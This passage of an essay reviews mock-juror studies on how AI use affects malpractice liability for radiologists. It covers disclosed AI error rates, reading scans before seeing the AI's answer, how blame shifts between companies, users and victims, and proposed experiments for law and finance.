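The radiologist missed the bleed in every version of the case, but participants sided against her much more often when the AI had found it. When the AI missed it too, this did not protect her significantly unless participants knew how rarely the AI missed bleeds.

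The error rates helped her considerably in the brain bleed case. The drops of about 7 and 6 points in the cancer case could be due to chance, because only about 136 people read each version. Reliably detecting differences that small would take roughly 750 to 900 people per version. The researchers suggest that participants may have reacted differently to the two illnesses and their outcomes.

Bernstein thinks that people tend to see AI as magic and that an error rate reminds them it can fail (Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*). Participants may instead have reasoned from the numbers. It seems sensible to disagree with a tool whose alarms are false half the time, and a bleed missed by a tool whose all-clears are 99% reliable was probably hard to see. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it used only one figure for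 each rate. A version in which 5% of the alarms were false would help. If any reminder that AI can fail protects the radiologist, that figure should too, but if jurors reason from the numbers, it should count against her.

A 50% false discovery rate is also a weaker excuse than participants seem to have thought. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the radiologist misses 15% of bleeds and wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients, and that her errors are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI flags 200 patients, 100 have a bleed and 100 are healthy. She clears 15 of the patients with bleeds and 90 of the healthy ones, so one in seven of the patients she clears has a bleed, which is a strong reason to ask a colleague. When the AI has also cleared the scan, only about one in 600 of the patients she clears has a bleed. Yet disclosing the AI's error rate helped the radiologist more when she had overruled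 the AI (24 points) than when she had agreed with it (16 points).

### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer

In a follow-up with 282 participants, the AI was always right and only the radiologist's way of working varied. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the case. A 50-year-old arrived at hospital with signs of a stroke, and his doctors needed to rule out a brain bleed before giving him t-PA, a drug that can make bleeding worse. The AI flagged the scan, but the radiologist saw no bleed. The patient was given the drug, which caused irreversible brain damage.

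In one version the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and 106 of the 142 people given that version (74.7%) sided with the patient. In the other she read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result, and 74 of 140 (52.9%) sided with the patient. The second figure is close to the 56.3% who did so in the earlier experiment when there was no AI.

This result is a little surprising, because a radiologist who reads the scan twice and still dismisses a correct warning might seem more careless. Participants may have given her credit for the extra effort or for forming her own view first. The abstract of *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* leaves both explanations open. Nobody has tested whether reading twice also helps when the AI misses the bleed.

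In AJMC's interview *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein describes the choice of whether to read a scan before seeing the AI's view as a trade-off between reading time and legal risk. Suppose one scan in 20,000 leads to a jury trial with $1 million at stake (both figures are invented). If jurors behaved like the participants, a 22-point fall in the chance of losing would be worth about $11 a scan, so a hospital would gain if the first reading cost less than that. Reading first may not make the diagnosis more accurate, though, since doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues did slightly better when they saw the AI's view first.

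### Blaming the company, the user or the victim

All the experiments above asked participants to judge a doctor. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, also let participants blame the company that deployed the AI. They gave each of 199 Americans two of four stories in which generative AI contributed to an accidental harm. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company, the person using the AI and the AI itself. They then learned that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, and divided the fault again without it.

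About 36% of participants had given the AI some of the fault in at least one story. When they could no longer do so, some of its share went to the user or the victim in 73% of these cases, rather than all of it going to the company. Part of this shift was arithmetic, because removing one party raises everyone else's percentage. After allowing for that, the user or victim still received extra blame in 27% of cases.

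One participant first assigned 10% of the responsibility to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. With the AI excluded, the participant assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. Suppose the loss is $100,000 and each defendant pays only its own share. If the company had taken on the AI's share, the victim would have received $90,000, including $55,000 from the company. Under the participant's final split, the victim would receive $75,000, including $30,000 from the company.

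In the story closest to medical advice, someone passed on an AI's weight-loss plan to a friend with kidney problems, who ignored a recommendation to see a doctor. On average, participants put 64% of the fault on the friend. With that share of the fault, he would recover nothing in states that bar claims by people who bear at least half of it. The result is weak evidence of how jurors would judge a maker whose chatbot gives bad advice, because in the story the company had not contributed to the harm.

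Hospitals may not get the same leniency. *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* reports that people held a hospital more responsible, and said they were more likely to take legal action, when an injury involved AI than when it involved only a doctor. The effect was weaker when the doctor had worked interactively with the AI, which Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes as combining the AI's input with her own independent assessment. Participants in both these experiments and Bernstein's follow-up reacted better to a doctor who did some thinking of her own.

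### From a written story to a verdict

The participants read a short account of a case alone, whereas real jurors see the scan, hear experts for both sides and discuss the case with one another. The researchers also often settled facts that lawyers would dispute. Tacconelli and colleagues, for example, told participants that the doctor's decision had caused the harm. At a real trial, an expert for the patient could also attack a disclosed error rate, perhaps by pointing out that one in seven cleared patients had a bleed.

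Discussion could make the effects larger or smaller. Suppose 12 jurors vote independently on a first ballot, each as likely to side with the patient as the participants in the brain bleed case were. When the AI found the bleed, a majority would favour the patient about 92% of the time. Disclosing the false discovery rate would reduce that to about 36%. If the majority usually persuades the rest, disclosure would lower the patient's chance of winning by about 56 points, compared with the 24-point drop in support among individual participants. But one juror who understands the figures might change the others' minds.

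The samples also differ from real juries. Tacconelli and colleagues excluded 43% of the people they recruited because they didn't finish the survey or failed attention checks. Nguyen and colleagues recruited only people with a university degree. In England judges, not juries, decide nearly all negligence claims, so American jurors' reactions are a poor guide to English judgments.

### Disclosure and defensive use

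The experiments suggest that published error rates would mostly help professionals who are sued. If the RISE Act gave a maker immunity for publishing its tool's performance, and a radiologist's lawyer used the figures to persuade the jury, the patient would lose her claim against the maker and have a weaker one against the radiologist.

Lawyers could also choose which figures to show jurors. If the radiologist had overruled the scan reader in the first example, her lawyer would mention its false discovery rate of 84%, while the patient's lawyer would say that it finds 95% of tumours. Both figures are correct, so a judge might have to insist that jurors hear both, along with the chance that a patient in this position was ill.

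The mock jurors' reactions suggest that the radiologists who said in a survey that they feel legally vulnerable when they override AI are right to worry. Baird says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that the resulting caution causes patients anxiety and needless tests. This caution may sometimes be worthwhile. In the earlier example, the tool flagged 190 people with a tumour and 980 without. If the radiologist accepted every alarm instead of using her own judgement, 882 more healthy people would have tests and about 28 more tumours would be found. That is 31 needless tests for each extra tumour, which many patients would accept for a dangerous cancer but not for a harmless cyst.

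Radiologists overrule AI less as they get used to it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of its positive results at first and 12% by the second year. Fear of lawsuits is one possible reason, but they may also have learned to trust the tool or had less time to question it, since each radiologist's monthly number of scans nearly doubled.

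Responsibility alone does not seem to make doctors more accurate. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, gave 96 doctors ten written cases and advice from ChatGPT. Doctors who were told that they bore full responsibility diagnosed 60% of cases correctly, compared with 59% for those told nothing about responsibility. A third group, whom the software reminded of their responsibility when they disagreed with the AI, got 72% right. Each group had only 24 doctors, and a statement on a screen is much less frightening than a lawsuit. Still, a hospital might improve diagnoses more by reminding doctors of their responsibility when they disagree with the AI than by telling them that they bear full responsibility.

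### The missing experiments in law and finance

There seem to be no comparable experiments on lawyers or financial advisers, and the medical results may not carry over. A lawyer who cites an invented case has made an error that anyone can check, so disclosing her tool's hallucination rate might make her look worse. A useful experiment would compare how participants judge a lawyer who cites an invented case and one whose tool overlooked a real case. It would also vary whether the client had agreed to a cheaper, unchecked service. Some participants should be judges, because a judge would decide such a claim in England.

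In finance, researchers could keep the client's loss the same and vary whether it came from a failed forecast, a misstated pension limit, or an adviser who overruled a correct warning from the software. Arbitrators decide most disputes between American investors and their brokers, so they would be better participants than the public. The experiment could also show whether people excuse a bad forecast more readily when it comes from a person than from software.

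Researchers could also rerun Bernstein's brain bleed case with the tool's maker as the defendant. A 1% false omission rate might persuade jurors that the tool was good and the miss unavoidable. It might also count against the maker, because it shows that the company knew its software would miss some bleeds.
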